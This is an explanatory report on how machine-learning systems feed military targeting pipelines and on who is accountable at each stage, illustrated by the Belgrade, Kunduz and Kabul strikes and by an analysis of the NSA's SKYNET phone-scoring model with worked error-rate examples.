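# Machine-learning pipelines that produce military targets, and who is accountable at each stage

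## From raw data to a recommended target: the stages and the people at each

A targeting pipeline is the chain of data, software and people that turns raw intelligence into a recommendation to attack a particular person, object or place. Armed forces ran such chains on paper, and later on databases, long before machine learning. Machine-learning models, which derive their rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer, now search drone video for vehicles, score people and buildings for signs of enemy activity, and rank the results for a human to consider. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reported uses in the American programme Maven, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and Israel's war in Gaza.

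Accountability for a target is hard to trace because so many people help produce it. One person decides where to point the satellite, another entered a building's function in a database years ago, a contractor's staff labelled the images used to train the model, and an officer signs off on the target. An imaginary example shows how the work is divided. The target is a long concrete shed with a loading yard, on the edge of a farming town. An informant, the only person involved who will ever go inside, has told his handler that fighters keep rockets there.

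### The joint targeting cycle

Outsiders can study the American procedure best, because the US military has released much of its doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, and divides the work into six phases, the joint targeting cycle:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, including who may validate targets.
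2. Staff develop and prioritise targets.
3. Planners match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects.
4. The commander decides, and planners assign forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the results.

The phases overlap in practice. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Dorsey (2025) finds that machine-learning software is used mainly in target development, weapons matching, and mission execution.

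The same cycle runs at two speeds. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, which are either scheduled for attack at a fixed time or held "on call" until needed. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and that were either unexpected or known but not scheduled. For these, crews work through six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), sometimes in minutes. The shed would be a deliberate target if analysts had watched it for a month, while a rocket launcher that drove out of the yard this afternoon would be a dynamic one. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in both, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the attack.

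The table below shows roughly how the stages of the pipeline correspond to the cycle. The software column lists typical kinds of software, and a given army may not use all of them.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical software | People in charge | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensor data, intercepts, informants | Images, video, transcripts, reports | Object detectors, translation models | Collection managers, sensor crews, handlers | 2, and throughout |
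| Aggregation | Material from all sources | One record per site | Record matching, language models | Database keepers, analysts | 2 |
| Classification | The record and its images | A label and a score | Object detectors, classifiers | Labellers, developers, testers, analysts | 2 |
| Recommendation | Scored records | A ranked proposal, with a weapon | Ranking models, weapon-effect models, language models | Target analysts, weapons planners | 2 and 3 |
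| Validation | The proposal and its file | A valid, restricted or rejected target | Search and summary tools | Intelligence agencies, lawyers, validating officer | 2 |
| Approval | Draft target list, damage estimates | An order to attack | Summary tools | Commander | 4 |
| Strike | The order | An attack, or a cancelled one | Tracking and guidance | Crews and their controllers | 5 |
| Damage assessment | Images and reports from afterwards | Findings, perhaps a second attack | Change detection | Intelligence and operations staff | 6 |

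### From sightings to a record

After the informant's report, a collection manager asks for satellite passes over the shed and some nights of drone video, and signals analysts look for phones that are often active nearby. The video shows trucks arriving after dark. In one intercepted call a man asks when "the pipes" will come. All of this is consistent with either rockets or irrigation.

Software is used at this stage mainly because of the volume of data. *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (Ploughshares Monitor, 2022) cites a journalist's figure of 45 people to handle what one Global Hawk surveillance drone sends back on a mission. ("Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to evaluating its destruction.) An object detector, a model that marks where in an image it finds a vehicle or a launcher, can scan the whole video and pick out the minutes that contain trucks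 for analysts to watch. But an analyst who watches only those minutes will miss what happens in the rest of the video, such as a farmer unloading seed.

Aggregation combines data from different sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example, MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Computer-vision models pick out vehicles and structures, language-processing models search the text, and according to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger an alert. A wrong link at this stage can do a great deal of damage. If software links the intercepted phone to the shed when the phone's owner lives across the road, every later stage will rely on that link, and after a while few people will remember that it was a guess.

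The official counterpart is the target database, the record of sites and their functions from which staff plan strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets rules for the Modernized Integrated Database, which American forces used at the time. Each facility has an identification number, coordinates, a description and a category code for its function. Many users can propose a new record or a correction, but in the controlled part of the database only accounts with the authority of a "responsible producer", the office in charge of that subject, can create, change or delete records. An analyst who notices that the shed has changed hands may therefore have to file a request and wait for another office to act.

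Several of these rules exist to deal with ordinary problems in records. One site may have two identification numbers, in which case the producer must pick the accurate one and move the reporting to it. Coordinates may lie more than a nautical mile from the centre of the site. Records also go out of date. When planning ahead of a war, staff must recheck target graphics (annotated images of a site) at least every five years. In a crisis, they must recheck the relevant ones as quickly as possible before operations begin. Commands also limit how old the intelligence behind a listed target can be. If it is too old, the target must come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. These rules are sensible, but they require the most rechecking just as a war starts, when analysts have the least time for it.

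The no-strike list is a separate record of sites that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), an instruction that the Joint Chiefs of Staff have since reissued, covers the stages from identifying and nominating a protected site, through verification and approval, to changing its status. A site can lose protection if, for instance, an army turns a school into a barracks. Some sites are listed for policy reasons rather than legal ones, and Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that not every attack on a listed site breaks the law. It is more dangerous to make the reverse mistake of assuming that an unlisted site is unprotected, because a civilian building has legal protection whether or not anybody has listed it. If a search of the no-strike list finds nothing at the shed's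 coordinates, that may only mean that nobody has entered it.

### What the models add

The object detector detects things with a visible shape, such as four trucks, a crane and an earth wall. A classifier takes features of the whole record, such as the night traffic, the phone and the informant's report, and outputs a score for how closely the site resembles past examples of weapons stores. Someone has also set a threshold above which the output counts as a target. If the shed scores 0.81, it becomes a candidate with a threshold of 0.80 but not with one of 0.85. This seemingly technical choice determines how many buildings come under suspicion, and it may have been a developer's default.

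In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can observe, from its functional ones, which describe what the target does and how. They warn that function is often hard to discern and takes careful reasoning from known facts. An object detector detects physical characteristics, but whether the shed is a military objective depends mostly on its function. Going from "trucks at night" to "weapons store" is an inference, whether a person or a classifier makes it.

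Three groups of people shape that inference before any analyst sees the score. They may work for a contractor and may never learn that the shed existed. Labellers mark examples by hand, and so decide in practice what counts as a weapons store. Developers choose the training data, the features and the type of model. Testers run the finished model on examples it was not trained on and measure how often it is wrong. If all the examples came from desert bases, a commander can learn little from a good test result about how the model will perform on sheds in farming country.

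The outputs of older software were easier to trace. Wood and colleagues date decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that people built by hand. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from fuel and speed, using a formula that anyone can check and that gives the same output for the same input. They note that the path from input to output is often hard to understand in learned models. An investigator may not be able to get an explanation of why the shed scored 0.81 that a court could use.

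At the recommendation stage, software ranks the candidate targets. Before machine learning, planners did this by weighing how much a site contributes to a larger enemy system, how soon its loss would be felt, and how fast the enemy could repair it. A model can now rank targets from data. Other programs propose a weapon. They predict damage from the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise language models as able to draft the accompanying summary.

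American procedure uses the word "nomination" for two steps. Staff first nominate the shed for development, which opens an electronic target folder. Once an officer has validated it, a command nominates it for attack in a given period. Writers on machine targeting mostly use the word for the proposal to strike. A system that presents the building, the choice of bomb and the casualty estimate together does some work earlier than the doctrine does, which places it mainly in phase 3. That probably saves time, but it may also make the proposal look more settled than it is, because the reviewer has yet to decide whether the shed is a target.

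### Vetting, validation and legal review

People then make two checks. They vet the target by assessing whether the intelligence supports the claim that it is a weapons store, and they validate it by assessing whether an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war.

Under the 2016 standards, a command sends its candidates to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the NSA. Each agency reviews the record within its own speciality and votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency abstains when it has no relevant expertise or no intelligence of its own, so a candidate can draw no objections even when only one agency knows anything about it. Agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours in expedited cases, and a session should hold about 20 targets. That pace suits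 careful work on a deliberate list, but a system that produces a hundred candidates a day would fill five sessions daily.

It is not entirely clear how much vetting the Joint Chiefs of Staff want. In 2016 they wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated", but allowed commanders to skip it at greater risk. In 2018 they called it optional and argued against vetting every target, because this would strain the agencies and take resources from the risky cases. Vetting is meant for targets that the commander considers likely to be mischaracterised or in both civilian and military use. That is reasonable as triage, but the shed is vetted only if somebody already doubts that it is a weapons store. The Joint Chiefs add that the agencies' answers clarify the risk of a strike but do not reduce it or shift any of it from the commander to the agencies.

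Validation belongs to the joint force commander, who can delegate it to a general or admiral. A military lawyer gives a recommendation, and the validating officer decides. Three legal principles frame the advice:

- Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
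- Precautions in attack means that attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm.

The lawyer usually has to apply these to the facts in the folder. If the folder mistakenly describes a shed full of pipes as a weapons store, competent legal advice based on that description will not protect the shed. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the standards' warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, damage the United States and its allies strategically.

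### Approval, strike and damage assessment

The shed reaches the commander as a line on a draft list. Staff condense the target folder into a brief and attach the weapon options, the estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property) and the chance that the weapon reaches its target. The commander can approve, reject or change the list. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no numerical process alone may decide whether to strike. Dorsey worries that software used at speed undermines this rule by turning a judgement about excessive harm into a comparison of two figures.

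The order then goes to the unit. Its planners and crew should confirm that the target is in the right place and still matters to the plan. This is the last chance to notice civilians at the target, such as children, and the crew can rely only on its sensors and the file.

Staff then compare images taken before and after the strike, estimate the physical damage, judge whether the site can still function, check how the weapon performed, and recommend whether to attack again. They should also assess the harm to civilians. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called that an operational imperative, and admitted that the military's literature on assessment did not yet include it. The omission can also affect the models' training data. A collapsed roof looks the same whether it covers rockets or pipes, so if nobody finds out what was underneath, the shed can go back into the data as a correct example.

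### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Everything in the pipeline up to the commander's order is decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself release a weapon. Dorsey quotes a November 2024 draft definition from UN negotiations, which describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The same object detector could send its output to an analyst in a decision support system or trigger an attack in an autonomous weapon.

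Dorsey thinks that more than a decade of diplomacy on autonomous weapons has made decision support look harmless by comparison. She and Marta Bo dispute the common assumption that a human will catch the software's mistakes. Drawing on reported Israeli use since October 2023, they argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that such systems are now involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace human judgement from legally important steps. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it presupposes that the software helps. The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is still worth keeping, because a person who can refuse is a real safeguard, though how strong a safeguard depends on that person's time, information and authority.

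### Five meanings of accountability

Suppose the shed held irrigation pipe, and seven people died in it. Strictly, accountability is the duty to explain one's part in the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When people argue about accountability, they use the word to mean at least five things, so they often talk past each other.

*Moral blame* depends on what a person did, what they knew and what they could have done otherwise. Anyone in the chain can be morally to blame without a court ruling, including a labeller who guessed or a developer who kept quiet about a bad test.

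*Criminal liability* is much narrower. A prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a particular crime with the state of mind that crime requires. An honest mistake about the shed is usually not enough to convict.

*Military discipline* covers disobeying orders and neglecting duty, even when the conduct falls well short of a war crime. Superiors can reprimand an officer, remove her from command or send her to a court martial. The army ordinarily cannot discipline a software company's engineers this way, and can hold them to account mainly through its contract with the company.

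A state's responsibility for an attack does not depend on finding a guilty individual. If the attack broke international law, the state whose forces carried it out owes reparation, even when each officer relied in good faith on the target file.

*The duty to explain in public* falls on the government and its commanders, who must say what happened, why they believed the shed was a target, and what they will change. This duty is separate from punishment, since they can explain what happened without punishing anyone and can also punish someone in secret. A public explanation depends on records. The Ploughshares Monitor raised the concern in 2022 that a decision-maker without enough control over a decision may be hard to hold accountable for it, and missing records make that harder still. For the shed, investigators would want the informant's report, the version of the model and its score that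 day, the threshold and who set it, the agencies' votes, the lawyer's advice, and the brief the commander read.

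## Three mistaken strikes without machine learning: Belgrade 1999, Kunduz 2015, Kabul 2021

American officials have explained three mistaken strikes in enough detail for an outsider to trace each error from stage to stage. In none of their accounts did a machine-learning model contribute to the mistake. In 1999 an intelligence officer marked an office in Belgrade in the wrong place on a map. In 2015 the crew of a gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz for a Taliban compound, and in 2021 a team watching drone video in Kabul mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The Belgrade office was a deliberate target, prepared over weeks. The other two targets were dynamic, and the people involved had hours or minutes.

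### Belgrade: an estimate that became a fact

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese and wounding 20. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. CIA director Tenet told the House intelligence committee that his agency had started with the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but no coordinates (Tenet 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). Staff consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of the three showed the directorate or the embassy's location at the time.

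An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position using "intersection" and "resection", methods soldiers learn for locating a distant point or themselves by drawing lines from known landmarks and seeing where they cross. These methods are accurate enough for general navigation but not for aiming a bomb. The building the officer chose was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate.

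An accurate database would have exposed the mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every military and intelligence database that listed it still gave the old site, some four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody entered that address in the databases. Tenet said that staff build these databases to catalogue targets, and that an embassy is not a target. He also described database upkeep as unrewarding work that managers often cut first when resources are tight. The agencies' priorities therefore left the records weakest on the places that most needed protection.

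Nobody at the three CIA meetings that reviewed the nomination asked how the officer had found the building. The file didn't mention that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They checked the coordinates only against a database entry that an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had made for this target. This check could reveal a typing error but not a wrong building, and Tenet called the process circular.

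Other checks worked as designed but were applied to the wrong building. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified at the same hearing that planners had noticed a sports facility nearby and timed the attack for midnight so that the facility would be empty. They also looked for embassies and hospitals near the coordinates and found none. Hamre said that officials at the approval stage had asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what its loss would do to the enemy, and how to limit the damage, but that they did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. He conceded that this was a mistake and said that a target folder for an urban building would in future have to state how the analyst had located the building and with what confidence.

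One officer doubted the target because he remembered seeing information that the directorate was a block away. Targeting was not his job, and he had come across the nomination by chance. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target, and that evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion. He left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned the building was on that night's list. He couldn't reach his first contact, and a second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

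Accounts of these calls differ. Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, reported that the man was on loan from another agency, knew Belgrade personally, and made his last call in the morning. In any case, he had no formal way to halt the strike, and his doubts never reached a senior manager. Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that even if the calls had stopped the bombing, that would not have shown that the system worked.

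The CIA announced its personnel actions in April 2000. It dismissed one employee and gave six others, including a senior official and four managers, punishments ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* (Carter, 2000). It also praised the officer who had raised doubts. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) describes the dismissed employee as mid-level and reports that the other sanctions also barred raises and promotions for a year. *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000) reports that American officials told Beijing of eight sanctioned CIA officers rather than seven.

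The CIA's accountability board found it hard to decide what each person involved deserved. Five months after the bombing, it sent the inspector general a memo, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999, heavily redacted), listing questions that his finished report had left open. The board wanted to know how the work was normally reviewed, whether anyone had passed on uncertainty about the location, and why someone who heard on 7 May that the building might be wrong had not told his supervisor. These are the right questions, because blame depends on what each person knew.

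A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called his client and the others scapegoats for a failure of the system. A CIA operative later sued, and Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports his claim that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew the city first-hand. Both men had an interest in saying so, but the testimony partly supports their complaint. Tenet told Congress that the mistake was not the work of one organisation or one individual. He accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence and kept his job. Military reviewers had passed the same file, and Hamre said of the Defense Department, "if there is a failure, it is our failure", but the penalties announced in April 2000 covered only CIA staff.

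### Kunduz: a correct no-strike list that the crew did not have

Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for half an hour on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. MSF had given the correct coordinates to several American officials, and this time staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which then ran American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East, confirms this in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

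The Taliban had captured Kunduz five days earlier. American special forces and their Afghan partners had been fighting for several days and nights from a police compound that the Americans had expected to hold for only 24 hours. The intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports the explanation given by General Joseph Votel, then the head of Central Command. The AC-130 gunship took off 69 minutes early to help the ground force, so the crew left without the no-strike information. The plane's satellite radio then failed, so the crew could not receive the information in flight. Soon after they arrived, someone fired a surface-to-air missile at the aircraft, and the crew moved several miles away.

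From that distance the crew entered the coordinates of the Taliban building, and their system pointed to an open field. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the Afghans had supplied the correct coordinates and that the aircraft was at the wrong angle to process them. The crew saw that the field was not the target, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the verbal description. They found the hospital, which, like the intended target, had a T-shaped building at its centre.

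The crew then rightly asked for confirmation. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that they described a large complex 300 metres southwest of the field, asked whether it was the target, and heard 15 seconds later that it was. But the controller who confirmed it had never seen the target, according to The Washington Times. He could only compare the crew's description with one that someone else had given him, which fitted both buildings.

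The military had two more chances to catch the mistake. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that when the gunship returned to its original orbit, its system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead. He also said that a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice the match. This was the only check in the sequence that could have compared the target with an independent record.

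Major General William Hickman, who led the investigation, found that the crew had watched the hospital and the people around it for 68 minutes before firing 211 rounds (Hickman, 2016, *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*). Neither the crew nor the troops on the ground knew it was a hospital. The firing began at about 2:08 a.m., and from about 2:19 MSF was telling American officials that its hospital was under attack. The message passed through several levels of command while staff tried to work out who was shooting, and the ground commander stopped the strike at about 2:38. CENTCOM judged several people's actions in those minutes inadequate. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the number at 42.

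The first error is hard to identify. It could be the early take-off, the radio, or the moment when the crew replaced coordinates with a description. Hickman blamed "leadership failures at many levels" over the days, hours and minutes before the first round. Campbell accepted only some of the general findings and rejected the rest as unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike. One recommendation he approved was that a headquarters that keeps the authority to approve an action should also bear the risk, rather than leave it with the units below.

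The penalties reached higher ranks than in the Belgrade case. In a press release, CENTCOM (2016) said the conduct of 16 service members warranted possible action. Campbell dealt with 12 of them. Five had returned to the United States, and he and Votel either handled their cases or passed them on. One officer was in both groups. The measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew. Those disciplined included a two-star general, the gunship's crew and members of the special forces, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). CENTCOM did not release their names.

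Nobody faced criminal charges. Campbell had concluded that some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the command said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that Meinie Nicolai of MSF disputed that standard, arguing that armed groups cannot escape responsibility simply by ruling out intent. The command also changed its practice so that aircraft now carry the no-strike database from take-off, which makes crews less dependent on a working radio.

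### Kabul: eight hours of watching the wrong man

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a Kabul house. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation.

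In September 2021, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the reasoning behind the strike. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack and repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. The surveillance team saw one stop at a site it associated with the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and followed the car for about eight hours. Linking the site to the group was the first serious error. Reporters for The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews, and found that he had been driving colleagues around and filling containers with water to take home.

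Once the team suspected a bomb plot, the ordinary events of his day seemed to support it. A man loading heavy containers into a car looks much the same from above whether they hold water or explosives, so seeing this should barely have changed anyone's estimate of how likely a plot was. Long surveillance is less reassuring than it sounds because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what people already believe, which can make a team feel very sure after eight hours of such sights.

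In November 2021, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed the strike on errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of law, including the law of war, and concluded that the team had sincerely believed it was stopping an imminent attack on the airport. He also disclosed that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time, and that his reviewers had been looking for such evidence when they found it. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information-sharing during strikes, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand.

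The first public explanation was also wrong. Officials said that secondary explosions pointed to explosives in the car, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its reconstruction. The military had begun its own inquiry by then and might have reached the same conclusion without the reporters. But the reporters were able to ask Ahmadi's colleagues and family what the containers were for.

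Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. Neither McKenzie nor General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, proposed punishing anyone, and in December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their recommendations. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process and procedure, and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership. Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's organisation, called the decision shocking.

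This is hard to reconcile fully with Kunduz, where the errors were also unintentional and the crew was under pressure too. One difference is that Campbell found breaches of the rules of engagement at Kunduz, while Said found no breach of law in Kabul. It is much easier to discipline an officer who has broken a rule, but a team can follow its rules and still be far too confident about what it sees.

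### Reviews that reused the error, and penalties without trials

More reviewers would probably not have saved the embassy, because they would have read the same file. Similarly, the controller in Kunduz and the team in Kabul based each new judgement on the description or suspicion that needed testing. In every case, better evidence existed outside the review: American officials had visited the embassy, the headquarters at Bagram had the hospital's coordinates, and Ahmadi's colleagues knew where he had been. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to check the original claim against a source that does not depend on it, and has to be able to stop the strike if the two disagree.

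The severity of the sanctions did not depend on the number of deaths or the time people had to get it right. The CIA dismissed one employee over the three deaths in Belgrade, the military removed one officer from command over at least 30 in Kunduz, and nobody lost a post as punishment for the ten in Kabul. Each time, officials gave much the same reason for going no further, that nobody had meant to hit the wrong target. That is a fair reason not to treat a mistaken analyst as a murderer, and heavy punishment for honest errors could teach staff to hide them. But it does not explain why so few of the penalties went to the people who had let the databases go out of date, sent crews out without the no-strike list, or set up reviews in which nobody had to ask how the analyst had identified the target.

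## How errors grow or shrink along the chain: SKYNET and a worked example

In Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul, people misjudged one building or one car at a time. A classifier repeats a misjudgement for everyone who fits the same pattern, so an investigator has to count its errors as well as trace them. SKYNET can be studied this way because its public record is unusually detailed. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used the programme to score mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers.

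### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Edward Snowden leaked the programme's slides, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The main set, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. In it, analysts asked whether they could start from a handful of couriers' phones and find others that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers), which were all those the NSA had seen in Pakistan and had not seen leave Pakistan or Afghanistan.

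The analysts used metadata, which shows when, where and with whom a phone connects but not what anyone says. From it they calculated 80 features for each selector. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones, which meant their owners travelled more. A second deck in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) lists other behaviour that interested the agency, including phones that only received calls, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back.

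The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The analysts had seven known courier phones to train it on. For comparison, they drw 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. They then used a standard method for scarce examples, holding out each of the seven phones in turn, training the model on the other six, and checking whether it could find the missing one.

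With the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18% of the other phones. The analysts' earlier, simpler method, which measured how far each phone was from an average courier, wrongly marked at least 20% at the same miss rate. The random forest was a large improvement, but with only seven couriers in the test set, the threshold depends on the scores of one or two phones. Finding four of the seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

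The results also depended on the comparison group. The simpler method did much worse than in earlier experiments once the analysts compared the couriers' phones only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, presumably because those phones resembled the couriers' more closely.

To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers they found there, keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, with half of the couriers still missed. Another measure, based on how high the held-out couriers ranked, got slightly worse. The method was also somewhat circular, because the analysts chose the new examples partly for their travel patterns and then used them to train a model that scored phones partly on travel.

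Finally, the analysts ran the model on all 55 million selectors. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had them under surveillance, and six of those were in the top 100. A random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track and called the results preliminary. That seems fair, but surveillance is a sign of earlier suspicion and doesn't prove that somebody was a courier. The slides don't show how many of the other 479 were undiscovered couriers and how many were false positives, such as lorry drivers.

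Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that the analysts thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. He told The Intercept (2015) that he belonged to neither group. As a reporter, he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received several of his recorded messages for broadcast, so his contacts and travel may well have looked like a courier's. He also had a number on a terrorist watch list, which suggests that the government suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. If the label was wrong, the watch list and the model shared an error, perhaps because both relied on his contacts and travel.

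### The 2016 criticism and the missing link to strikes

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup criticised SKYNET in the technology magazine Ars Technica. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, they noted that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, that the US government had classified most of the dead as extremists, and that those people may have been innocent. They also quoted Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic".

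Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that a false-alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million people is about 99,000 people. The lower rate of 0.008% comes to 4,400. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, a number invented here because the slides give none, the model would find 500 of them. About one marked phone in 200 would then be a courier's at the higher false-alarm rate, and about one in ten at the lower rate. These totals would apply only if the agency had marked every phone above the threshold. There is no sign that it did, and the slides discuss only the top 500.

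Ball also objected to how the NSA tested its model. He told Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to assess it properly, and that the assessment was worthless if the agency trained and tested on the same records. The slides show that the analysts did hold out each courier before testing, which partly answers his objection. But the NSA already knew about all seven couriers. If they belonged to one network with shared habits, data on six of them would help the model find the seventh but would be little help with couriers who worked differently. Nextgov reports a related complaint that the agency does not seem to have tried the model on new data.

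The weak point of the Ars Technica article is its inference from scores to deaths. Nobody has published evidence that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. In the second deck, the courier models are one input among several, and a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. Nextgov found the programme's purpose unclear and said it might only have guided surveillance. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that his score had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that he lacked standing, partly because he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike.

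That ruling came before the court had heard any evidence, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the scores. The worry was reasonable, because Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". SKYNET is good evidence of how an intelligence agency tested a classifier on people, but we can learn little from it about who died.

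### A worked example with a million people

The later stages of SKYNET are secret, so an invented example is used here to show what happens to such errors on the way to a strike. In this example, an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are combatants. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is therefore 1%. The army's model correctly marks 90% of the combatants, or 9,000 people. It also wrongly marks 1% of the other 990,000 people, which adds 9,900 false positives.

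The model's precision, the share of marked people who really are targets, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%. Yet it classifies 98.9% of the million people correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. Nobody can therefore judge an error rate, such as the 10% that journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender system, without knowing which group of people it is a percentage of.

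A human reviewer then checks each marked person. The table compares a weak reviewer, who rejects 20% of the false marks, with a strong one, who rejects 90%. Both keep 95% of the true marks. The army then attacks the place where it believes the person is, and it is right about the location 80% of the time.

| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants marked by the model | 9,000 | 9,000 |
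| Others marked by the model | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Combatants still listed after review | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Others still listed after review | 7,920 | 990 |
| Precision after review | 51.9% | 89.6% |
| Strikes that hit a combatant | 6,840 of 16,470 (41.5%) | 6,840 of 9,540 (71.7%) |

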